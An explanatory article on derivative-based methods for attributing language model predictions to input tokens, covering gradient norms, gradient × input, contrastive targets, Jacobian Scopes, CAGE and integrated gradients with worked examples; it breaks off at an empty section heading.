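# Gradient and curvature-based attribution of language model predictions to input tokens

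## What it means to attribute a prediction to tokens

Token attribution is a group of techniques for explaining the output of a language model. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and is the unit in which the model reads and writes text. Each technique takes a prompt and one of the model's predictions, usually the next token, and gives every token of the prompt a number meant to express how much it mattered to that prediction. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of someone debugging a summary that contains an invented fact, who may want to know whether the source document or the model's own earlier words led to it. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists pruning unneeded context and detecting some poisoning attacks as other uses.

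Many of these techniques use derivatives, which measure how fast the model's output changes as its input changes. They are attractive mostly because they take little computation. Deleting a thousand tokens one at a time to measure their effects takes a thousand more runs of the model. A single backward pass, the procedure that also computes derivatives during training, scores all thousand tokens at once. The meaning of the scores is less obvious and depends on how the model turns a prompt into a prediction.

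### From tokens to probabilities

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation as a running sum. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector that is often a few thousand numbers long, in a table with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. From then on, it computes only with vectors. Attribution depends on this step because we can take a derivative with respect to the numbers in the embedding of "France", which can change smoothly, but not with respect to the word itself.

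Each position in the prompt now has a vector, and every layer adds something to it. The attention block moves information between positions. At position *i*, each attention head computes a weight for every position up to and including *i*, with the weights summing to one, then takes the weighted sum of transformed copies of those positions' vectors. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back. A normalisation step precedes each block. Its original form, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift. Models such as Llama 2 skip the subtraction and only rescale. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) still describes nearly the same layout, with a gated feed-forward block.

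After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, the unembedding matrix. The result is a list of scores called logits, one for each token of the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For a token *w* with logit *z_w*, the log-probability is therefore

log *p_w* = *z_w* − log Σ_v exp(*z_v*),

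where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

An attribution method explains a single number, its target, which is usually the logit or the log-probability of one token. Ferrando and colleagues point out that logits have no absolute scale, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If a token in the prompt raises every logit by two, it will look important when the target is the logit of "Paris" but irrelevant when the target is the log-probability of "Paris". The target can also be the difference between two logits, for example to explain why the model predicted "Paris" rather than "Lyon".

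### Three senses of "mattered"

Take the prompt "The capital of France is" and a model that predicts "Paris". Surely "France" mattered. But that can mean several things.

Attributing the prediction "Paris" to the token "France" can mean that the prediction is sensitive to "France", so that a slight nudge to the token's embedding would change the logit of "Paris" a lot. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) measures this sensitivity as the largest change in the logit that any nudge of a fixed, tiny length could cause. Sensitivity describes only the effect of very small changes to the prompt's embeddings, and the nudged vector is usually not the embedding of any word.

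It can also mean that "France" contributed a good part of the logit. Ideally, the contributions of all the tokens add up to the target, or to the difference between the target and its value on some reference input that represents an empty prompt. A contribution can be negative, since a token can count against the prediction.

It can also mean that the prediction would be weaker without the word. A token's removal effect is the target on the full prompt minus the target on the prompt without that token (here, "The capital of is").

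Sensitivity and contribution can rank the same inputs in opposite orders, even in a trivial model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two investments whose total value in ten years is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The total is more sensitive to the second investment, where an extra dollar adds $10 instead of $1.05. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes more, accounting for $105,000 of the final capital compared with $10,000 from the second. Both rankings are correct, because sensitivity is about where to put the next dollar and contribution is about where the final capital came from. The two also have different units, since sensitivity is an amount of output per unit of input and contribution is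 an amount of output (*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, 2022).

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, found the same difference in a trained network. They generated data in which the outcome was the sum of three inputs and the square of a fourth, plus noise, and trained a small network on 2,000 examples. The plain derivative was close to one for each of the three linear inputs on practically every example, whatever the input's value. Multiplying the derivative by the input recovered how much each input had added. This contribution still depends on the reference. One of the inputs averaged 2, so its contribution averages about 2 when the reference is zero and about zero when the reference is the input's own mean.

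In the investment example, the removal effect equals the contribution because taking out the first investment loses exactly $105,000. In a language model, the two can differ. The tutorial for Captum, a software library for attribution, considers a model that predicts golf as a hobby if a person is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast, Florida. For a lawyer in Palm Coast, deleting one fact changes little because the other is enough for the prediction, but deleting both may cut the probability sharply. Removing one token at a time would therefore give both facts a score near zero, even though the prediction depends on at least one of them being present.

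It is also unclear what "taken out" means. Deleting "France" leaves "The capital of is", and the model's reaction mixes the loss of the word with the oddness of the remaining string. Replacing the embedding with zeros does not solve this. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained to predict the next token never learn to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information, whereas models trained to fill in masked words do have such a state. Substituting a real alternative can give a clear result, but only relative to that alternative. Captum's tutorial replaces "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" and finds that, compared with "Seattle", "Palm Coast" counts in favour of "playing golf" and against "hiking".

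Ancona and colleagues prove that the main derivative-based contribution scores and one-at-a-time removal agree on every subset of inputs only if the model behaves linearly. Attention weights, normalisation and feed-forward blocks make a transformer nonlinear, so we should expect some disagreement between methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Koenen and Wright argue that methods disagree mostly because they measure different quantities, and less because they differ in quality. Their evidence comes from small networks on tabular data, so how far this explanation applies to language models is an open question, but it is at least a reason to establish what a score measures before judging how good it is.

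### Slope and change of slope

Let *f* be the target and *x* the concatenated embeddings of the prompt's tokens. The gradient of *f* contains its slope with respect to each number in *x*. The part for token *i*, *g_i*, is a vector with as many entries as the token's embedding. It points in the direction in which a small change to that embedding raises *f* fastest, and its length is the sensitivity that Liu and colleagues define.

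A slope describes a curve well only near the point where it is measured. The Hessian, written *H*, holds the second derivatives, which describe how each slope changes as each input changes. For a six-token prompt with embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the gradient has 24,576 entries and the Hessian has about 604 million, so no practical method writes out the Hessian in full. Within the Hessian, the own block *H_ii* describes how the slopes for token *i* change as token *i* changes, and the cross block *H_ij* describes how they change as token *j* changes.

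The Taylor expansion puts the two together. If each embedding *x_i* changes by some amount *δ_i*, then, to second order,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σ_i g_i·δ_i + ½ Σ_i δ_iᵀ H_ii δ_i + Σ_{i<j} δ_iᵀ H_ij δ_j.

The new value is roughly the old value, plus each token's slope times its step, plus a correction for each token's own curvature, plus a correction for each pair of tokens that change together. If only one token changes, the pair corrections are zero.

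The function sin *a* + cos *b*, with both inputs at zero, shows the purpose of the second-order correction. The slope in *b* is zero there because the cosine is at its peak, so a first-order estimate predicts that moving *b* has no effect. Moving *b* to 0.5 lowers the output by 0.122. The second derivative in *b* is −1, so the expansion with the second-order term predicts a drop of 0.125.

The expansion also ties the senses of importance to one another. Taking token *i* out by setting its embedding to zero is a step of *δ_i* = −*x_i*, so that

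f(x) − f(x with x_i = 0) ≈ g_i·x_i − ½ x_iᵀ H_ii x_i.

The first term on the right is gradient × input, a common contribution score and a first-order estimate of the removal effect. Ancona and colleagues give an exact version, in which the removal effect equals the input times its average slope as that input alone goes from zero to its actual value. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue from the same expansion that first derivatives can miss a token's influence altogether where the slope is flat. This is mathematically correct, but a second-order estimate can still be inaccurate, because the expansion is reliable for small steps and deleting a word is a large one.

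### Faithfulness, plausibility and two kinds of ablation

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. If a method gives its top score to a comma, most readers will suspect the method, and they may be right, but the model may also have relied on the comma. Captum's tutorial uses a prompt about a lawyer named Dave who lives in Palm Coast, ending "His personal interests include". A derivative method ranked "lives" as the most important token for the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". Few people would have guessed that token, and the tutorial does not test whether the model made much use of it.

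Jacovi and Goldberg also show how an unfaithful explanation can be useful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the answers whose highlights looked sensible, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement or human-made labels.

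No one has a record of what the model used, so faithfulness is usually tested by erasing the top-scored tokens and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this test to an assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. They report the assumption without endorsing it, and the example of the lawyer in Palm Coast violates it. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and establishing it for particular models, tasks and inputs. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with proxy tests whose results can vary between tasks and models.

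The literature often calls such erasure "ablation", but the same papers also use that word for removing parts of an attribution method. Liu and colleagues run "token-ablation" benchmarks, in which they take tokens out of the prompt, while Pramanik and colleagues run ablation studies that leave out parts of their own scoring formula. Here, a removal test means deleting, masking or zeroing tokens, which helps assess whether the scores match the model's behaviour. Component ablation means switching off one part of an attribution method to see how much that part contributes to the method's performance.

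### From image classifiers to generated text

Derivative scores came to language from computer vision. In 2013 Karen Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of an image classifier's score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to the pixels, and displayed its size as a map of the regions that drove the classification. The maps were noisy. According to Ancona and colleagues, researchers first multiplied the gradient by the input to sharpen the maps, and interpreting the product as a contribution to the score became more important later. By 2017 there were several such methods, including integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.

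An image classifier produces one output per image, so one map explains it, but a language model makes a new prediction for every token it writes, and each prediction has its own set of scores. When Captum's tutorial explains a 15-token continuation of the 18-token prompt about Dave, the result is a grid of 270 scores. Summing each column gives one score per prompt token for the whole continuation, but the sum doesn't show which output tokens the score came from.

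Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen's example is a request to translate "The dog is black" into French. By the time the model reaches "noir", its input includes its own "Le chien est", which helps to predict that an adjective comes next. Scores computed over the whole input concentrate on those words. If only the tokens of the request can receive a score, the same method attributes the prediction to "black". Nguyen measured this effect with integrated gradients on 120 factual questions put to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model. The model's own earlier words received 29 per cent of the total attribution, and the question 25 per cent. Those earlier words were themselves a response to the question, so concluding from these figures that the question counted for less would be what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

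## Scores from a single gradient

The derivative scores that take the least compute need one run of the model and one backward pass. During the run, the software keeps the intermediate values of every layer. We then pick a target, such as the logit of "Paris", and the backward pass applies the chain rule from that logit back through the layers to the embeddings. One pass gives the gradients for every token in the prompt because most of the computation is common to all of them. Each token's gradient *g_i* is a vector with thousands of entries, and the last step reduces it to one number.

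This method does not specify which target to differentiate or how to reduce each token's gradient vector to a score, and either choice can change which token scores highest.

### Turning a vector into a score

The gradient norm is the length of the vector, ‖*g_i*‖. Suppose we nudge token *i*'s embedding by a small vector *δ* whose length is at most *ε*. To first order, the target changes by

g_i·δ = ‖g_i‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ ≤ ε ‖g_i‖,

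where *θ* is the angle between the nudge and the gradient. A cosine is never more than one, so no nudge of that length can raise the target by more than *ε*‖*g_i*‖, and a nudge of length *ε* that points along the gradient reaches this limit. The norm is therefore the largest first-order change per unit of nudge. A nudge in the opposite direction lowers the target by the same amount, so the norm has no sign and cannot show whether a token supports the prediction or counts against it.

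Some papers, including *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), instead add up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This sum is the L1 norm. Multiplied by *ε*, it gives the largest first-order change when each entry of the embedding can move independently by up to *ε*.

Gradient × input is the dot product *g_i*·*x_i*, which can be positive or negative. It estimates the effect of only one change, shrinking the embedding to zero, which is usually not the most damaging change. A few papers use the same name, or "input × gradient", for a different score. Liu and colleagues, who use it for comparison, multiply the embedding and the gradient entry by entry and take the length of the result, which is never negative.

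Three invented tokens with two-number embeddings show how far these scores can diverge.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Norm of elementwise product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (0.1, 3) | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| C | (1, 1) | (2, −2) | 2.83 | 0 | 2.83 |

Each score ranks a different token first. The target is very sensitive to token A, but almost all of that sensitivity lies along the second axis, where A's embedding is zero. Shrinking A's embedding to zero moves it only along the first axis, where the slope is 0.1, so A's estimated contribution is small. Token C has two entries whose contributions are equal and opposite. They cancel in the dot product, which is right if the aim is to estimate the effect of removing the whole token. The elementwise norm ignores their signs, so it ranks C highest.

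The elementwise norm also depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate token B's embedding and gradient together until both lie along the first axis, each becomes (1.41, 0). The gradient norm and gradient × input stay the same, but the elementwise norm rises from 1.41 to 2. It is hard to say what this score measures, and a result for "input × gradient" in one paper may not hold in another.

The scores also combine differently when a tokeniser splits a word. In an example from Captum's tutorial, "Palm" becomes "Pal" and "m", which mean little separately. Adding the gradient × input scores of the pieces gives the first-order contribution of the whole word. With gradient norms, the square root of the sum of the squared norms gives the sensitivity to a small joint change in both pieces.

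### Logits, log-probabilities and contrasts

Using the log-probability as the target removes evidence that raises every logit alike, but it brings in the model's confidence. Differentiating the formula for log *p_w* gives

∇ log p_w = ∇z_w − Σ_v p_v ∇z_v = Σ_{v≠w} p_v (∇z_w − ∇z_v).

The right-hand side compares the chosen token with each of its rivals and weights each comparison by the rival's probability. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99, the weights add up to only 0.01, so the gradient is tiny even if the prediction depends heavily on "France". The ranking of input tokens within one prediction can be unaffected, because the small total weight scales all their gradients equally. But differences in score size between a confident prediction and an uncertain one mostly reflect the difference in confidence.

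A contrastive target is the model's output for the predicted word minus its output for one alternative. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced these targets for language models, with the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word helps explain why the next one ends in "-ing", but not why the model chose "barking". When the alternative is "crying", the contrastive target highlights "dog", and when it is "walking", the target highlights "stop". Evidence for an "-ing" form raises the outputs for both candidates, so it largely cancels in the subtraction.

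Contrastive scores for two tokens *w* and *f* use ∇(*z_w* − *z_f*) in place of ∇*z_w* and then reduce the vector as before. Logits and log-probabilities give identical results because the sum over the vocabulary is the same for both tokens and cancels. Contrastive gradient × input equals the difference between the two tokens' ordinary gradient × input scores. The contrastive norm, however, must be computed from the difference of the gradients, since two long gradients can be nearly equal.

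Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences that differ by one word, which makes one of them ungrammatical, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". For 12 kinds of pair, they wrote rules to mark the word that determines which sentence is grammatical, here "teenagers". On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores ranked the marked words higher overall than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the marked word and the prediction. These results are mainly evidence of plausibility, because the rules mark the words a linguist expects the model to use.

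They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The contrastive version of gradient × input helped slightly. The students were right 61.4 per cent of the time without an explanation, 64.0 per cent with gradient × input and 65.6 per cent with the contrastive version. On sentences where GPT-2 was wrong, they were right only 52 per cent of the time with the contrastive version, barely better than chance.

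The hard part in practice is finding a suitable rival. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used contrastive targets to study why small Qwen3 models fail on benchmarks of instruction following, mathematics, coding and agentic tasks. They computed scores with a modified form of gradient × input. For each failure, they looked for the earliest token at which the answer left a correct path. Four language models proposed candidates, and human annotators checked those on which at least two agreed. The rival was the highest-ranked alternative that, when substituted for that token, returned the answer to a correct path. They also required a logit gap of more than 1, so that the wrong token was more than 2.7 times as probable as the rival, partly because low-precision arithmetic alone can shift the gap by about 0.5.

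Only 17 per cent of the agentic failures and 41 per cent of the mathematical ones passed all these checks. Tan and colleagues found the scores informative for some of these failures but not for others. Many errors apparently don't involve a choice between two tokens, so there is no obvious pair for a contrastive target to use.

### Jacobian Scopes

The target can also be a property of the whole prediction, such as its confidence. Liu and colleagues treat this case and the single-logit case in one scheme, called Jacobian Scopes.

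Let *y* be the model's vector at the final position after the last normalisation step, so that multiplying it by the unembedding matrix *W* gives the logits. The Jacobian *J_t* is the matrix of derivatives of *y* with respect to the embedding of token *t*, and contains everything a first-order analysis can tell us about that token's effect on the prediction. Computing it in full takes one backward pass for each entry of *y*, or 2,048 passes for LLaMA-3.2 1B. Jacobian Scopes avoid this by choosing a single direction *v* in the space of *y* and measuring movement along it. The score is

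Influence_t = ‖vᵀ J_t‖.

The product *v*ᵀ*J_t* is a vector-Jacobian product, the basic operation of a backward pass. Differentiating the scalar *v*ᵀ*y*, with *v* held fixed, gives this product for every token at once. By the argument above for the gradient norm, the score is, to first order, the most that a unit-length change to token *t* can move *y* along *v*.

Semantic Scope sets *v* to the target token's row of *W*. Then *v*ᵀ*y* is that token's logit, so Semantic Scope is the same as the existing gradient norm. Setting *v* to the target's row minus a competing token's row gives the contrastive norm. Fisher Scope involves second derivatives of the change in the distribution and uses the direction in which the predicted distribution changes fastest.

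Liu and colleagues illustrate Semantic Scope with a text in which LLaMA-3.2 1B predicts that a person is "liberal" or "conservative". The prediction of "liberal" was most sensitive to "Columbia" and that of "conservative" to "the South", which they present as a sign of political bias. After a system-style instruction, the logit of "truthful" was most sensitive to "deceive". Because the scores are unsigned, this result would be the same whether "deceive" had raised or lowered the logit of "truthful". Only a signed score or removing the word could distinguish the two cases.

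Temperature Scope asks which tokens control the model's confidence. It splits *y* into its length *β* = ‖*y*‖ and its direction *ŷ*, so that the logits become

z = W y = β W ŷ.

For a fixed direction *ŷ*, increasing the length *β* spreads the logits further apart and makes the distribution more peaked. If two entries of *Wŷ* differ by 0.1, the odds between those tokens are 2.7 to 1 when *β* is 10 and about 20 to 1 when *β* is 30. *β* therefore acts as the inverse of the temperature setting, which divides the logits when a model samples text. Temperature Scope uses *β* as its target. The derivative of a vector's length is the unit vector in the same direction, so *v* is *ŷ* and the score is ‖*ŷ*ᵀ*J_t*‖.

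Liu and colleagues designed it for forecasting numbers, where the model often spreads its prediction over neighbouring values in a bell shape. Suppose that near the peak the entry of *Wŷ* for the number *n* is −*b*(*n* − *μ*)² + *c*, with *b* positive. The probability of *n* is then proportional to exp(−*βb*(*n* − *μ*)²), which is a normal distribution with variance

σ² = 1 / (2βb).

Doubling *β* halves the variance, so the tokens that control *β* also control the width of the forecast. Ordinary text tokens don't lie on a number line, but a similar argument works with entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. With *Wŷ* fixed, the derivative of the entropy with respect to *β* is −*β* times the variance of the entries of *Wŷ* under the predicted distribution. This derivative is the same for every prompt token, so ranking tokens by their effect on *β* also ranks them by their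 effect on entropy.

The condition that *Wŷ* stays fixed matters because a real change to the input alters the direction of *y* as well as its length, and the change in direction can also affect the model's confidence. Temperature Scope captures only the effect of the change in length. In LLaMA models, the final normalisation step brings the vector to a fixed length before multiplying each entry by a learned factor, so the length of *y* can vary only because those factors differ from entry to entry.

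In their main demonstration, Liu and colleagues wrote time series as two-digit numbers separated by commas, such as "29, 30, 45", because LLaMA-3.2 has one token for every two-digit number. One series came from the Lorenz system, a simplified model of the atmosphere whose values swing between two regions without ever repeating exactly. The highest scores fell on earlier stretches that resembled the last few values before the cut-off. This fits a conjecture that language models forecast by finding the best match in the history and copying what came next.

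On Brownian motion, a random walk with no recurring patterns, recent values received higher scores. The researchers added a steady drift to the Lorenz series to test whether the model disregards history that no longer resembles the present, and the scores of the early values fell. In one random walk, however, a sudden drop around position 100 by chance resembled one near the end, at position 360. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model treated such coincidences as informative.

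Semantic Scope is poorly suited to such data. In one example, the model spread its forecast over about 20 numbers, but Semantic Scope explained only the logit of the true value, "84". The plots reasonably support using Temperature Scope to form hypotheses about forecasting, but they cover only a handful of series, and the link to copying is based on visual similarity between the highlighted stretches and the end of the series.

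These scores take little time to compute. For a translation prompt on an NVIDIA RTX A4000 workstation graphics card, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027 seconds. In training, the backward pass normally takes longer than the forward pass because it also computes derivatives for the model's parameters. Attribution needs only the derivatives for the embeddings, so the software can skip those for the parameters.

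### Explaining several generated tokens

An answer usually has more than one token. The simplest way to explain a whole response *y_1*, …, *y_L* to a prompt *x* is to add up the log-probabilities of its tokens,

F = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),

and to treat *F* as the target. One backward pass is again enough. Since the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, gradient × input for *F* equals the total of the scores for the separate output tokens. Norms don't behave like this, because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel before we take the length.

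Confidence also affects the scores for a long answer, because many of its tokens are nearly certain given the ones before them and add almost nothing to the gradient of *F*. The total mostly reflects the tokens the model was less certain about, which may not be the ones a reader cares about.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this target but replaces the gradient. The goal is to explain how much *F* falls when an end-of-text token masks the chosen prompt tokens, and slopes at the original prompt only approximate the effect of such a large change. The method therefore runs the model on the original and masked prompts and uses each operation's average slope between the two runs. The resulting signed scores add up to the measured change in *F*.

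A gradient can miss part of the prompt's influence when only the last part of the answer needs explaining. The log-probability of a late token treats the earlier output as fixed, so its gradient includes the prompt's effect on the internal vectors at those earlier positions but not its effect on which tokens the model wrote there. The omitted effect can account for much of the prompt's influence when the model writes out an intermediate result and then uses it.

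Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover this indirect influence with a method called CAGE. CAGE can use any method that scores a single prediction, including the gradient methods above. For each generated token, it scores every earlier token, whether from the prompt or the model's own output. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so that the scores for each generated token sum to one. It then passes these shares back through the intermediate tokens to the prompt.

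Suppose a prompt states that Anna bought three boxes of four pens and then gave away five. The model first writes that she had 12 pens, then that 7 are left. Suppose also that the step about 12 pens has attribution scores of 0.9 for the boxes and 0.1 for the gift, while the answer has scores of 0.1 for the boxes, 0.3 for the gift and 0.6 for the step. If we count only the answer's direct scores for the prompt, the gift appears three times as important as the boxes. CAGE also divides the step's 0.6 between the boxes and the gift in proportion to the step's own scores. The boxes then receive 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the gift 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36, so the boxes rank higher.

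With the shares in a matrix *M*, whose prompt rows are zero, the general formula is

Y = M (I − M)⁻¹ = M + M² + M³ + …

Each successive power of *M* covers paths one step longer, and the series ends because no token can influence an earlier one. CAGE explains an output of several tokens by adding their rows of *Y*. Walker and Ewetz also give a formula for a single row, but applying it once covers only paths with at most one intermediate token. In their experiments, they score sentences by averaging the token scores over each pair of sentences.

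Multiplying shares along a path is an assumption, not a consequence of the chain rule, because no derivative passes through the choice of a token. Walker and Ewetz therefore describe CAGE as an abstraction, not an account of the model's internal computation. Setting negative scores to zero makes a sentence that counts against the answer look the same as an irrelevant one. They argue that the step is justified because negative shares flip sign as they pass along a path and can erase the scores of important sentences. Without the division by row totals, the values in one of their examples grew until one sentence's score was far larger than the rest.

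The component ablation of CAGE, on 100 questions each for Qwen3 8B and 14B, supports this only in part. The full version clearly did best when the underlying scores came from deleting sentences, but removing the two steps made almost no difference when the scores came from gradients multiplied by attention weights.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) sets up a similar matrix for models that read images as well as text, again to trace evidence that reaches an answer through intermediate reasoning. Tracing these paths requires a separate set of scores for every generated token. With a plain gradient score, a 500-token answer takes 500 backward passes, while the summed log-probability takes only one.

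## Gradients added up along a path

A single gradient describes the model at one point, the prompt as it stands. If the target has levelled off there, the gradient can be close to zero even though the prompt raised the target a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients (IG) to repair this failure. They illustrate it with the function

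f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(*z*) equals *z* when *z* is positive and zero otherwise. The function is zero at *x* = 0, rises in a straight line to 1 at *x* = 1, and stays at 1 from then on. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient norm and gradient × input are both zero. Yet *x* is the only input, and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

The same situation can arise in text when either of two facts is enough for a prediction, as with the lawyer in Palm Coast. Let *a* and *b* be 1 if the corresponding fact is present and 0 if it is absent, and let *f*(*a*, *b*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*). When both facts are present, the gradients of *f* with respect to *a* and *b* are both zero, and removing only one fact leaves *f* unchanged.

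### From a reference input to the prompt

IG starts from a reference input *x′*, moves in a straight line to the real input *x*, and averages the gradient on the way. The score of token *i* is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ g_i(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where *α* runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real input, and *g_i* is the token's gradient at the point in between. In the first example, with zero as the reference, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so IG is 1, which is the whole rise. In the example with two facts, each has an average slope of 0.5 over a distance of 1 and scores 0.5. IG therefore splits the credit between two facts that both the gradient and one-at-a-time removal score at zero.

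In both examples the scores add up to the change in the output. This property is called completeness:

Σ_i IG_i = f(x) − f(x′).

Completeness follows from the chain rule. When *α* increases by a tiny amount, the target changes by that amount times the sum of (*x_i* − *x′_i*)·*g_i* over all tokens. The sum of these changes along the line is both the total change in the target and the sum of the scores, so the two are equal. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. If a logit is 8 on the reference and 14 on the prompt, a token with a score of 3 accounts for half of the rise.

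Software replaces the integral with a sum over *m* evenly spaced points:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) Σ_{k=1}^{m} g_i(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)).

With *m* = 1, the only point is the real input, and if the reference is zero, the formula reduces to gradient × input. In the first example above, five steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the true difference, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise comparing the sum of the scores with the difference in output and adding steps if the two differ. Pramanik and colleagues warn that IG can understate influence near sharp transitions. The exact integral includes any sharp rise on the line, but a sum with too few steps can miss it. Comparing the sum with the difference in output would usually reveal the error.

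### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues did not trust the available tests of attribution methods, because a poor result could come from the method, the model or the unnatural inputs that the test creates. They therefore listed properties, or axioms, that a good method should have. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the reference differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must have a nonzero score. Plain gradients violate this axiom in the example above, while any complete method satisfies it. A related axiom requires a score of zero for any input that the function does not depend on. Implementation invariance requires identical scores for two networks that compute the same function. Linearity requires that the scores for a weighted sum of two models be the same weighted sum of the two models' scores.

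These requirements resemble those for dividing the cost of a joint project fairly, a problem in economics. A theorem from that field shows that only path methods, which add up gradients along a route from the reference to the input, satisfy completeness and the other axioms. Among single routes, only the straight line also always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values.

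The straight line is still a choice. Sarpong and Commey note that each proof of IG's uniqueness fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. If we also allow averages over several paths, other methods satisfy the axioms too. For example, a function might output min(*a*, *b*), the smaller of two inputs that both start at 0 and end at *a* = 1 and *b* = 3. On the straight line, *a* is always the smaller, so IG gives it the full score of 1. If we raise *a* first and then *b*, the output changes only while *b* rises, so *b* gets the credit. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley value from game theory does, gives each input a half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

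Completeness also does not guarantee that the scores describe what happens near the prompt. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that any complete and linear method can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes. IG measures an input's contribution rather than the output's sensitivity to it, so in the opening example *x* gets a score of 1 at *x* = 2, even though a small change to *x* there doesn't affect the output.

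### Choosing an empty input

Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image, which is a real input to an image classifier but shows nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues replace every embedding with zeros, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a length of zero would represent no importance. They accept that the zero vector is not a valid input. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), which applies IG to the language model RoBERTa, lists three alternatives: the embedding of the padding token, the embedding of the mask token, and the average embedding over the vocabulary.

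That study leaves special tokens, such as the start marker, unchanged in the reference so that their scores stay at zero. In the formula, *x_i* − *x′_i* is zero for any token that the two inputs share. Such a zero results from the choice of reference and does not show that the model ignored the token.

Mask tokens are a natural reference for models trained to fill in masked text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses the mask embedding as the reference for Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked positions. Training includes masks and words but never blends of the two, so the paper's argument that the path runs through states seen in training holds only at the two ends. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead follows a straight line from the model's internal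 vectors with the prompt masked to those with the prompt present. It computes separate scores for each generation step, which add up to the effect of inserting the prompt at that step. Ordinary decoder-only models have no mask token, so neither approach carries over directly.

Expected Gradients averages IG over many references, which are usually real data rather than empty inputs. *XU-RS* (2026) uses it to explain a language model's uncertainty about medical exam questions, with other exam questions as references. The scores explain how the model's uncertainty about one question differs from its uncertainty about the others. Since the method compares embeddings position by position, the references must be the same length as the prompt, and the fifth token of one question may be compared with an unrelated fifth token of another. To prepare the references, *XU-RS* runs them under the original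 prompt's settings, which can change the model's output on them, and measures how much it changes.

A matched pair of prompts avoids the problem of unrelated tokens. If "The capital of Italy is" is the reference for "The capital of France is", the line runs between two real prompts and only "France" can receive a nonzero score. Arora and colleagues apply IG to such pairs, though they score the model's internal components rather than its input tokens. As with any contrast, the result explains only the difference between the two prompts, so "capital" scores zero however much the prediction depends on it.

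*FRInGe* (2026) defines the reference as a prediction, the one with the most even spread of probabilities, rather than as an empty input. This suits a classifier better than a language model. With no information from the prompt, a language model should still rate "the" as more likely than "Lyon", so an even spread over the vocabulary is not an obvious neutral point.

### Paths that stay closer to text

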